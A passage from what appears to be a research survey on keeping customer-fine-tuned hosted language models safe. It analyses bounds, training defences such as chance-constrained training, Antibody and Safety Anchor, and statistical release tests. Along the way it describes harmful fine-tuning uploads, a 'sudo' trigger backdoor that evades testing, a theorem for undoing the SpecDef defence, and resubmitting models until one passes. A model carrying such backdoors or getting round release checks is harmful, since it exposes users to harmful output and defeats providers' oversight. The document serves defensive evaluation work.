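If the provider has the original data, those three terms are zero, which leaves S ≤ 2C/λ. The bound then holds for any upload, including upload A, the entirely harmful file. A model that always answers as the safety data does may be terrible at the customer's task, but its task loss can be at most 2C higher than the trained model's. Because training minimises the total loss, the trained model's safety loss can exceed that model's by at most 2C/λ.

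If no model may give either answer to the single harmful request used earlier a probability below 1%, C is about 4.6. The bound is then 9.2 when λ is 1, 1.0 when λ is 9, and 0.09 when λ is 99. The compromise model's actual S is 0.64, 0.08 and 0.003, so the bound holds but is more than ten times the actual value in each case.

The bound of 2C/λ becomes much looser for real text. Chen and colleagues state their assumption as an upper limit on log-probabilities, which always holds because a log-probability is never above zero. Their proof also needs a lower limit, which means that no answer can be too improbable. If a model gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, the log-probability of a 100-token answer could be as low as −1,382, so C would have to be 1,382. To bring 2C/λ down to 1, the provider would need a λ of about 2,760, and the customer's data would then have hardly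 any effect on training.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible model. Real training doesn't, but a simpler bound survives. If the total loss is no higher after training than before, then

rise in safety loss ≤ fall in task loss / λ

For example, if the task loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and λ is 10, the safety loss can rise by at most 0.15. The provider can measure all these quantities for any upload, but it could just as easily measure the safety loss directly.

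A harder problem is whether the safety data represents the requests people will send. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by treating Orca, their general instruction dataset, as the original safety data and trying two substitutes with identical prompts. GPT-4 wrote the answers in Orca and one substitute, and an older model wrote the answers in the other. The substitute with GPT-4's answers kept the model closer to Orca at every positive λ tested. This supports the theorem's claim that similar answers help, but it provides little evidence about harmful requests that appear in neither dataset. Because S is an average, the answers to a few prompts can also still become much less safe.

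### Theorems 3 and 4: a limit on how far the weights move

The second approach needs no safety data. The provider treats the weights as coordinates and lets training move them at most a distance r from the base model. Theorem 3 gives

S(customised model) ≤ S(base model) + L × r

where L is the most that the safety loss can change per unit of distance from the base model, anywhere within that radius. If L is 10 and r is 0.5, the safety loss can rise by at most 5.

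This follows directly from the definition of L, so it holds for every model within the radius, whatever the data and however badly the training went. But L is hard to determine, because a provider would have to find the worst possible change among all the ways of moving billions of weights. Chen and colleagues don't estimate L for any model.

Theorem 4 guarantees the customer some progress. Let G be the excess task loss, as in Theorem 2, g the gradient of the task loss at the base model, and K a limit on how quickly that gradient can change. Then

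G(customised model) ≤ G(base model) − ‖g‖² / (2K)

This is because one downhill step of length ‖g‖/K lowers the task loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2K). If ‖g‖ is 2 and K is 4, a step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by at least 0.5.

The theorem omits the condition that the step must fit within the radius r. If r is zero, the model can't move, so it can't improve. In the same example with r = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is r‖g‖ − Kr²/2 = 0.18. The guarantee also applies whether or not the task is harmful, so on upload A the model is guaranteed to get better at the harmful task.

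In Chen and colleagues' experiments, keeping the weights closer to the base model preserved its behaviour on Orca. But the fine-tuned model learned less of the new task than it did with the penalty on safety loss.

#### Small movements can do a lot of damage

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested whether staying close to the base model keeps a model safe. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and penalised its distance from the safe starting point. The weights were 0.90 from that point after 60 steps and 0.88 after 600, but the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. When they trained the model to classify 500 film reviews as positive or negative, without the penalty, its weights moved by more than 2.

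A limit of 1 would therefore have allowed the harmful model and excluded the ordinary one, although training might have found another good sentiment model closer to the start. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which allows large losses of safety within a small radius if L is large. The result suggests that a radius wide enough for useful learning is too wide to guarantee safety, but the experiment used a penalty rather than a strict limit, so it doesn't show what a much smaller radius would have done.

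Blocking particular directions of weight change may not work either. Lu and colleagues restricted LoRA to rank 1, chose the matrix A at random and trained only B, which left the training very little freedom. With each of eight random choices of A, training on harmful data raised the harmful score above 65%. The eight weight changes were almost at right angles to one another, as one would expect from random choices, so blocking one harmful direction leaves many others open.

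### Chance-constrained training

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the damage to safety examples instead of the distance moved. Their method, chance-constrained training, is the closest of the recent ones to a guarantee. It starts from a safety-trained reference model and 5,000 prompts with safe answers. As before, Δℓᵢ is how much the loss on safe answer i has risen since the start. The constraint is

share of safety examples with Δℓᵢ > τ ≤ α

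They set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. A rise of 0.1 means the safe answer has lost about 10% of its probability, and an α of 5% means this may happen on at most one safety example in 20.

#### From a count to a slope

Training can't work with this share directly, because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp, which gives each example the value

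max(1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ), 0)

Every example over the limit gets a value of at least 1, so if the average value stays below 5%, the share of examples over the limit does too.

They set β to 10, and with τ at 0.1 the formula becomes max(10Δℓᵢ, 0). An example that has worsened by 0.05 counts as half a violation, one that has worsened by 0.3 counts as three, and one that has improved counts as zero. Requiring the average to stay below 5% is the same as requiring

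average of max(Δℓᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

The method in *Beyond Average Safety* still limits an average, despite the paper's title. But in this average, improvements on some prompts can't cancel damage on others, so the method also limits how many prompts can be badly damaged.

#### Correcting each training step

Let v be the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights, and let g now stand for the ramp's average minus α. While the model is within the limit, g is negative. Its gradient ∇g is the direction in which safety worsens fastest. At each step, the method looks for the direction d closest to v that satisfies

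∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ is a positive constant. If the model is exactly at the limit, g may not rise. If there is still room, g may rise a little, and if the model is over the limit, g must fall. The solution is

d = v − m∇g, where m = max(0, (∇g · v + κg) / ‖∇g‖²)

Suppose the model has only two weights and is at the limit, v is (3, 4), and ∇g is (1, 0). Then m is 3 and d is (0, 4). The correction removes the movement that would damage safety and keeps the rest. If there were enough room for κg to be −1, d would be (1, 4). When v already satisfies the condition, m is zero and training continues as usual.

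With exact values and very small steps, this would keep the model within the limit for any upload. But calculating g exactly would require running all 5,000 safety examples at every step. Entesari and Fazlyab use only 10 per step, and they acknowledge that the resulting noise can break the constraint. If 10% of the safety examples were over the limit, twice the permitted share, about 35% of batches of 10 would contain none of them. They suggest adding a safety margin, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The listed optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each weight's change separately, so the weights may not move exactly in the corrected direction.

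#### Results when half the file is harmful

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 examples, of which half came from an ordinary task and half were harmful requests with compliant answers. The ordinary tasks were judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, and solving school maths problems. They trained for 20 epochs and repeated each run with three random seeds. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by task accuracy, both in percent.

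| Model and task | Reference model | Ordinary training | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, reviews | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, news | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 34.0 / 92.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, maths | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, reviews | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, news | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 53.6 / 90.2 |
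| Qwen-3.5-9B, maths | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reviews | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 78.5 / 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The average harmful score stayed within about one percentage point of the reference in every row, even though half of the training data was harmful. But the reference models were not very safe, so the models trained with this method were not very safe either.

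The customer loses little on reviews and news. In maths, the protected Qwen-3.5-4B solved 26.7% of the problems, less than half as many as with ordinary training and slightly fewer than the 28.0% that the released model solved. The protected Qwen-3.5-9B also did worse at maths than its released version. (These scores may understate what the models could do, because the test cut off answers after 256 tokens.)

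Changing the limit, α, hardly changed the outcome. On film reviews with Qwen-3.5-4B, the harmful score was 31.4% with α at 20% and 31.3% with α at 1%. Entesari and Fazlyab take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means a provider can't use α to choose how safe the model will be.

#### The same test on upload B

Upload B, with 950 maths problems and 50 harmful pairs, has the same composition as another of their tests. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B:

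| Model or method | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Reference model | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary training | 47.0% | 66.5% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5% | 62.3% |
| Lisa | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Chance-constrained | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.4% | 14.7% |

Most customers would choose SafeGrad. Its accuracy was about four points lower than ordinary training's, and it left the model about as safe as the released version. Chance-constrained training produced a somewhat safer model, but one that solved far fewer problems. That model also ended 3.6 points above its reference, so it was slightly less safe than when it started. A provider could use either method to keep a model no less safe than the released version, but would need a stricter method to preserve the extra safety training.

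### Giving harmful examples less weight

Nguyen and colleagues try to reduce the influence of harmful examples in the customer's file. Their method, Antibody, acts before and during the customer's training.

In the first stage, the provider trains the model to refuse and adds to the training loss the amount by which a small change in the weights could lower the loss on harmful answers. This aims to put the model in a region where the loss on harmful answers is flat, so that harmful examples have small gradients and barely move the weights at first. The provider also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated training step on harmful examples.

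In the second stage, the software compares two probabilities for each example in a batch: that of the uploaded answer and that of a generic refusal. Leaving out an adjustable setting, the score and weight are

rᵢ = log p(uploaded answer) − log p(refusal)

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

A maths solution with a score of 2 and a harmful answer with a score of −3 would get weights of 99.3% and 0.7%. The model's existing tendency to refuse thus filters the data, and the provider doesn't have to label anything.

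The formula gives the filter two weaknesses. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so if every example is harmful, as in upload A, the harmful examples get all the weight and only the first stage offers any protection. And if the base model tends to refuse the hateful posts in upload C, the content-moderation data, the filter gives the least weight to the examples the customer needs most.

### Anchoring the model's response to harmful prompts

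Lu and colleagues focus on the last step of the model's calculation. Before choosing a token, the model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers called the final hidden state, h. The score of each possible token t is h · wₜ, where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Because wₜ is fixed, changes to the earlier weights can make a harmful first token more likely only by changing h.

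The provider therefore records h for a few harmful prompts, called anchors, before the customer's training. During training, it adds a penalty for moving away from the recorded values:

task loss + λ × average squared change in h on the anchors

Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and a λ of 50, but even a single anchor lowered the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. They explain this by showing that the hidden states of other harmful prompts are close to the anchor's, while those of film reviews are further away. When they applied the penalty to earlier layers instead, the harmful score stayed above 50%, presumably because the later layers could undo the penalty's effect.

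The hidden state at the end of a prompt determines only the first token of the answer. An attacker could therefore try training the model on answers that begin like refusals and then comply. Lu and colleagues did test a different hidden attack, in which the model complied only when the request ended with the word "sudo". Their method reduced the harmful score on such requests from 65.7% to 4.7%.

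### What the developers of these methods report

The next table gives the results each team reported for its own method. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and files that were 20% harmful, and Lu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and files that were 10% harmful. The result for ordinary training is listed first, followed by the result for training with the defence.

| Method and task | Harmful score | Task performance |
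|---|---|---|
| Antibody, reviews | 36.3% → 1.5% | 92.7% → 93.6% |
| Antibody, news | 34.6% → 1.2% | 85.4% → 87.3% |
| Antibody, maths | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Antibody, general instructions | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |
| Safety Anchor, reviews | 67.8% → 5.8% | 94.6% → 94.2% |
| Safety Anchor, news | 69.7% → 5.1% | 91.0% → 90.1% |
| Safety Anchor, maths | 71.1% → 5.6% | 82.8% → 82.6% |
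| Safety Anchor, general instructions | 74.2% → 6.2% | 43.9% → 45.8% |

(For general instructions, performance is how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.)

These results may not hold for every file, so a provider still has reason to look further. Antibody did worst on general instructions, perhaps because the training was five times as long or because harmful requests look more like general instructions than like maths problems. Neither team's main tests used more than 30% harmful data, so they don't show what would happen with upload A.

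### What rival teams find

Methods usually look weaker when another team tests them. All three teams trained models on film reviews mixed with harmful data and tested three older defences. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Method | Nguyen and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, 20% harmful | Lu and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, 10% harmful | Entesari and Fazlyab: Qwen-3.5-4B, 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
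| Ordinary training | 36.3% | 67.8% | 54.6% |
| Vaccine | 44.2% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Booster | 14.3% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| Lisa | 22.9% | 52.5% | 48.9% |

Booster more than halved the harmful score in one test, made little difference in another and raised it in the third. Only Lisa lowered the score in all three tests, but never to below 20%. The team running each test was promoting its own method, so it had less reason to find the best settings for competing methods. Even so, a provider can't assume that a result from one model and dataset will carry over to its own service.

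Antibody also lost much of its advantage when Entesari and Fazlyab, who developed a rival method, tested it on maths files in which half the data was harmful. Its harmful scores were 51.9% on Qwen-3.5-4B, 49.2% on Qwen-3.5-9B and 72.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers had reported 1.2%, although their test used different models and a different share of harmful data.

Antibody still had a lower harmful score than chance-constrained training in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Its safety training meant it started from much safer models, with harmful scores of 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6% before training on any customer data. A method that starts from a safe model and loses some of that safety can end up safer than one that preserves the safety level of a less safe reference model.

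Entesari and Fazlyab then tried to get both benefits by applying their constraint to Antibody's safer reference models. The harmful score rose in all nine cases, by 12 to 22 percentage points. They suggest that the loss on their safety examples didn't capture all the extra safety, and that their settings may have been too loose for the new references. The result weakens the idea that the method keeps any reference model as safe as it was. The method limits the loss on chosen answers, and a model can become noticeably more harmful while that loss changes little.

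### Methods that slow down harmful training

Another approach is to make harmful training so slow that attackers give up. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that anyone can download.

The SpecDef method relies on the fact that training needs smaller steps where the loss curves more sharply. For a single weight w with loss ½Kw², a training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηK, so the weight grows without limit if η is above 2/K. The learning rate therefore has to be below 2 when K is 1, and below 0.0002 when K is 10,000.

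SpecDef creates such curvature by enlarging the singular values of some weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input. It then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. However, an ordinary learning rate now breaks the training, and a rate low enough to avoid this makes no progress.

The researchers tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified by an earlier method meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, training to restore the knowledge broke down at all five learning rates. Ten earlier defences failed the same kind of test. At the highest learning rate, training restored the knowledge in every case, within about 130 steps on average.

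But Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo their own defence, SpecDef. Suppose M is the largest singular value in a network with n layers. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to M^(1/k) without changing what the model does. For example, the attacker can replace one matrix whose largest singular value is 10,000 with four whose largest singular values are 10, adding three layers. A second theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to increase curvature without limit. The weakness therefore applies to a broad class of methods, not just SpecDef.

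This result matters less for a hosted service because the attack requires adding layers to the model and retraining it, which a hosted customer can't do. The provider also has little use for SpecDef, which slows harmless training too, because the provider can refuse a job or stop it early.

Controlling the training settings can also help a provider that uses Antibody. Rosati and colleagues argue that a flatter loss is a poor defence for open models because it lets an attacker train with a higher learning rate. Antibody depends partly on a flat loss, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its harmful score began to rise substantially at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times their usual one. A hosted provider can prevent customers from choosing that rate by fixing it, which it couldn't do if they had the weights.

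### A limit that a provider can enforce on every upload

A provider can enforce the chance constraint exactly if it stops relying on small batches. It can save copies of the model during training, measure each copy on all 5,000 safety examples, and return the most recently saved copy that stays within the limit. If none does, it returns the reference model, which always passes because it can't be worse than itself. This supports a promise for every upload, with no assumptions about the optimiser or the data:

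"Whatever you upload, at most 5% of the examples in our safety set will have a safe answer that is more than 10% less likely than under our reference model."

A customer with upload A may get the reference model back, and so may a customer with a harmless file if ordinary learning breaks the limit early. The provider could make this less common by combining the check with SafeGrad or Antibody. But the promise covers only particular answers to a fixed list of prompts. In the tests that combined Antibody with the chance constraint, harmful scores rose by at least 12 points during training meant to hold this same limit, so a provider can't extend the promise to how often the model will answer new requests harmfully.

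## What testing the finished model can guarantee

A provider can test a customised model before anyone uses it to find out how often it answers new requests harmfully. The usual promise is to release only models that pass. A provider can keep this promise for every upload by withholding any model that fails. The value of the promise depends on what passing shows about the model.

### The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run

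After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, which include hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and instructions for illegal acts. If more examples in a category fail than its preset threshold allows, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. In a job log that Fraser and colleagues reproduce, the test took about 13 minutes.

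Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm it checks for in the training data. If the model produces harmful answers above an "acceptable rate", the customer can't deploy it. Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable. Its test may outlast OpenAI's, since Microsoft has extended existing customers' access to training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini while OpenAI is winding down its service.

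Neither company's guide gives the thresholds, the prompts, the number of prompts or the judge's error rate, so a customer can't work out a model's failure rate from the fact that it passed. Neither guide's list of categories includes deception, which is one of the signs of emergent misalignment.

The standard may also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer says a model failed the test even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same seed and settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, but didn't explain whether the fault was in the training or the test.

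### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model answers a share p of requests harmfully, and the provider tests it on n requests drawn independently. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 independent tests is just under 5%. A provider that sees no failures in that many tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For other limits at the same confidence level, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit.

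| Limit on the harmful rate | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Common safety tests are too small for the stricter limits. If the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench count as a random sample, a model that gives no harmful answers to them has shown a harmful-answer rate below about 0.7%. But each of the 44 categories has only 10 prompts, so a model with no harmful answers in a category could still have a rate of up to 26% there.

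A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes the 2,995-prompt test only 22% of the time. If the provider allowed one failure and used about 4,740 prompts, the same model would still pass only 31% of the time. A 0.1% limit would have ruled out all four base models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, even before fine-tuning, because each had a harmful score of at least 5.1%.

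The 95% means that a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of released models are below the limit. Suppose 1,000 customised models take a 300-prompt test with no failures allowed. If 900 of them answer 1% of requests harmfully and the other 100 never do, the provider releases about 44 of the 900 and all of the 100. About 31% of the released models then have a harmful rate of 1%. If only 100 of the 1,000 had that rate and the rest never answered harmfully, models with that rate would make up about 0.5% of those released. To guarantee anything about its released models as a group, a provider therefore also needs to know what share of the models it trains are at or above the limit.

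### The option of returning no model

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built this kind of test into the definition of an acceptable learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of bad behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. An algorithm a that receives data D must then satisfy

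Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For a hosted service, g could be the harmful rate minus 1%, and δ could be 5%.

A common way to meet this requirement has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the upper limit is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

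The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will usually look safer on that data than it really is.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting their grades from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In 200 simulated trials of insulin treatment for diabetes, a Seldonian algorithm never switched to a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. It could still improve on the initial treatment after three to six months of data.

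An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the requirement, because returning nothing counts as safe. Always returning the base model exploits the same loophole. To show that its service is useful, a provider would have to publish how many fine-tuning jobs return a model, and preferably how many harmless jobs do.

Returning the base model instead of nothing is safe by the stated standard only if the base model itself meets the limit, and the base models in the previous example would not.

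With upload A, the entirely harmful file, a model that learned the task would almost certainly fail, and the customer would get nothing.

### Applying the test to language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. The researchers train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score below a limit. They make this limit stricter than necessary so that the model is more likely to pass the final test.

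For that test, the language model answers prompts that played no part in its training. The upper limit on its average cost is

average cost + t × s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of prompts, and t depends on the confidence level. For 90% confidence and a large m, t is about 1.28. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 8, and the model passes if the upper limit is at most zero. With 1,000 prompts the upper limit is about 0.02, so the result is "No Solution Found". With 4,000 prompts it is about −0.14, and the same average passes.

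Their Theorem 4.2 states that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The proof uses only the final test, so a provider could apply the same test to a model trained on any customer's file. But "unsafe" here means that the average cost is too high, so a model that gives a few very harmful answers can still pass.

In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times on 1,000 prompts with δ at 10%. All 30 candidates passed and were safe on a large separate set of prompts. This result agrees with the theorem but barely supports it. If 30 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just under δ. These trials were not fully independent, because the 30 training sets were resampled from the same data.

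The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a similar constraint but no final test. They used Llama-3.2-3B and five cost limits, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29, so the stricter constraint didn't obviously reduce helpfulness. However, these experiments were about making a model helpful and harmless in general, and none involved a customer's task or a customer who uploads harmful data.

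### Conformal policy control

HC-RLHF gives the customer the whole candidate or nothing. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, look for something in between. They combine a safe model with an optimised one and use data to decide how far the combination may move from the safe model. If the safe model gives answer a to prompt x with probability p₀(a | x), and the customised model with probability p₁(a | x), the combined model gives it with a probability proportional to

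min(p₁(a | x), β × p₀(a | x))

As β goes from very small to very large, the combination changes from the safe model to the customised one. The method estimates how often each combination would fail by reweighting answers from the safe model that someone has already labelled as acceptable or not. It starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimate, including a margin for error, would go over the chosen limit. The provider can serve the combination without retraining anything, by drawing answers from one of the two models and rejecting some so that the rest have the right probabilities.

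The safe model complies with the single harmful request used earlier 1% of the time, and the customised model complies 99% of the time. Between those two rates, the combined model complies with probability β / (1 + β), which is 50% when β is 1 and 5% when β is about 0.053.

But the same β applies to every prompt. Suppose the safe model solves a maths problem 50% of the time and the customised model 80%. With β at 0.053, the combined model solves it 50% of the time, so the customer gains nothing. The method works better when the customised model has stayed fairly safe, because β can then be large enough to keep the improvement.

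The guarantee is also weaker than the one from a Seldonian test. It limits the failure rate on average over requests and over the data used to choose β, so a particular customised model may exceed the limit. It includes an allowance for how much β could change if one labelled example were different. It requires a safe starting model and a stable mix of requests. In practice, the researchers approximate some of the weights because exact ones take too long to calculate.

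None of their experiments tested whether a customised chat model refuses harmful requests. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design problem. Over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the problem's rules without the method, which let the researchers hold that rate near their chosen limit. A moderate limit also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

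### Customers who resubmit

A model that answers 1% of requests harmfully has a 4.9% chance of passing a test with 300 prompts and no failures allowed. If a customer submits ten such models and the provider tests each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰ ≈ 39.5%

After 50 submissions, the chance that an unsafe model has passed at least once is about 92%. This can happen even if the customer isn't trying to cheat. In its failure message, Microsoft asks customers to review their data and resubmit, and OpenAI suggests using the failed categories to decide what to improve. Good changes to the data produce a safer model, but a customer who keeps resubmitting without important changes will also pass eventually.

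A provider can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the attempts. For example, it can design the test for attempt k so that a model at the limit passes with probability at most

5% / (k × (k + 1))

These probabilities add up to no more than 5%, however many attempts there are. With a limit of 1% and no failures allowed, the test grows slowly:

| Attempt | Largest chance of wrongly passing | Prompts needed |
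|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 477 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 |

The extra prompts cost little. Counting the attempts is harder, because a customer can open another account or make small changes to the file and call it a new project. The provider also needs new prompts for each attempt. If it reuses the old ones, the customer can learn from each verdict, and the later models are no longer independent of the test.

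The same problem arises within a single job if the provider tests several saved copies of a model and releases the one that looks safest. Prinster and colleagues point out that choosing by estimated risk favours candidates whose estimates are too low. Each copy tested should therefore count as an attempt.

*SNPL* (2025), a paper on improving decision rules under several safety limits, describes a test for several outcomes that divides the permitted error among them and returns to the baseline if any one fails. Dividing a 5% error among 13 categories would allow each about 0.38%, and testing for a limit of 1% would then take 554 prompts per category. A provider that publishes a separate upper limit for each category needs this correction to be 95% confident in all 13 at once. It doesn't need the correction if it only promises to block any model that fails a category, because a model over the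 limit in one category must still pass that category's test, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

### When real requests differ from the test

The arithmetic applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a test draws equally from 13 categories, and a model gives harmful answers to 13% of requests in one category and none in the others. Its overall rate of harmful answers on the test is 1%. If half of real users' harmful requests fall into that category, the rate for those users is 6.5%.

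Attackers also choose their requests and can try as often as they like. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests from the test distribution, someone who sends 1,000 requests from that distribution has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee may weaken as users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Microsoft's release test appears to use the evaluation tools described in the company's *safety evaluations transparency note*, which lists several gaps in their coverage. The tools work best in English. Their tests for hateful and unfair content cover some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft recommends that human experts review the results.

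### When the judge is wrong

A test counts only the answers the judge flags as harmful. If the judge recognises only 80% of harmful answers, a flagged rate below 0.1% means the true rate of harmful answers is below 0.125%. The correction is small, but it assumes that the provider knows what share of harmful answers the judge recognises, and that this share holds for the customised model.

False alarms cause more trouble at strict limits. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will get about 30 flags in 2,995 tests and almost certainly fail. People would have to check the flagged answers, as well as a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses.

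Microsoft compared its automated judge with human labellers on 500 short English texts, using a severity scale from 0 to 7. The two agreed closely on self-harm and sexual content but less well on violence and hate. The comparison is hard to interpret because the judge and the labellers followed somewhat different instructions, and because Microsoft counted matches within one or two levels as well as exact ones. The company also warns that the judge may rate severe violence as "low" or "very low". The judge in the study by Fraser and colleagues had previously scored 81% on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with people after correcting for chance.

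Counting harmful answers also doesn't measure how bad they are. Fraser and colleagues' customised GPT-4o mini gave fewer harmful answers than the base model, but a few of its answers to requests for hate speech, including a death threat, were more abusive than anything the researchers saw from the base model.

### When behaviour depends on something the test leaves out

A customer can train a model to behave safely unless a request contains a secret word, such as the "sudo" in Lu and colleagues' test. If no test prompt contains the word, adding more prompts won't reveal the unsafe behavior. The model could pass 2,995 tests, or three million, and still comply with almost every harmful request that includes the word.

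The condition can also be unintentional. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can be a prompt that resembles the training data. Testing with system prompts and formats from the customer's file should catch some of these cases, but a provider can't try every possible secret word.

Even ordinary settings can affect how harmful a model's responses are. Temperature, which users can often change, controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, though the ranges overlapped. Their Mistral models showed no clear difference. The researchers recommend testing the settings that users will be able to choose, including extreme ones. A provider could instead fix the temperature at the value it tested.

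### Variation between training runs

A test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model trained with the same file and settings. In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues measured how much the result can vary with unimportant changes to training. They trained two small open models on two ordinary datasets, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved a copy after each of five epochs. Including copies of one model trained on its own answers, they had 150 copies to test with SORRY-Bench.

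When the same models were tested five times each at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the base models. One fine-tuned model refused a request to insult Asian students in one test and wrote a hostile answer in another.

Changing the seed added to the variation. The gap mentioned earlier, between harmful scores of 0.73 and 0.82, came from a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs. It includes chance differences in both the training and the answers. At a temperature of 0, where only the training differed, the scores still varied somewhat. Scores also varied a lot when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Alpaca with five seeds.

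If the permitted harmful score were 0.78, the same Llama training run could pass or fail depending on the seed. So a provider can't test one model and apply the result to another trained on the same file. It has to test the exact copy it will serve, and test again if it retrains on a newer base model. A customer who resubmits an unchanged file also gets a new model with a different true rate, which may by luck be below the limit. Releasing that model is not a mistake, but the customer may reasonably wonder why the first one failed.

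OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests as well, but the test questions can get a customer's account flagged. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of 10 questions in the safety test. They finished the work without those questions.

### Testing task performance

Both companies leave customers to measure whether the model does its task. OpenAI has an Evals platform that customers could use for this, but plans to shut it down on November 30, 2026. Microsoft offers a tool for comparing the base and customised models on the customer's own test data.

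A provider can't certify an improvement without knowing what counts as one. For upload C, the content-moderation data, the customer can supply posts with correct labels, and the score is the share that the model gets right. For upload D, the software-vulnerability data, someone has to decide what makes an explanation of a security flaw good, and the provider may not employ anyone who can. In Thomas and colleagues' method, the user defines bad behaviour and the algorithm handles the statistics. The same arrangement works here, with the customer defining the score and the provider running the test.

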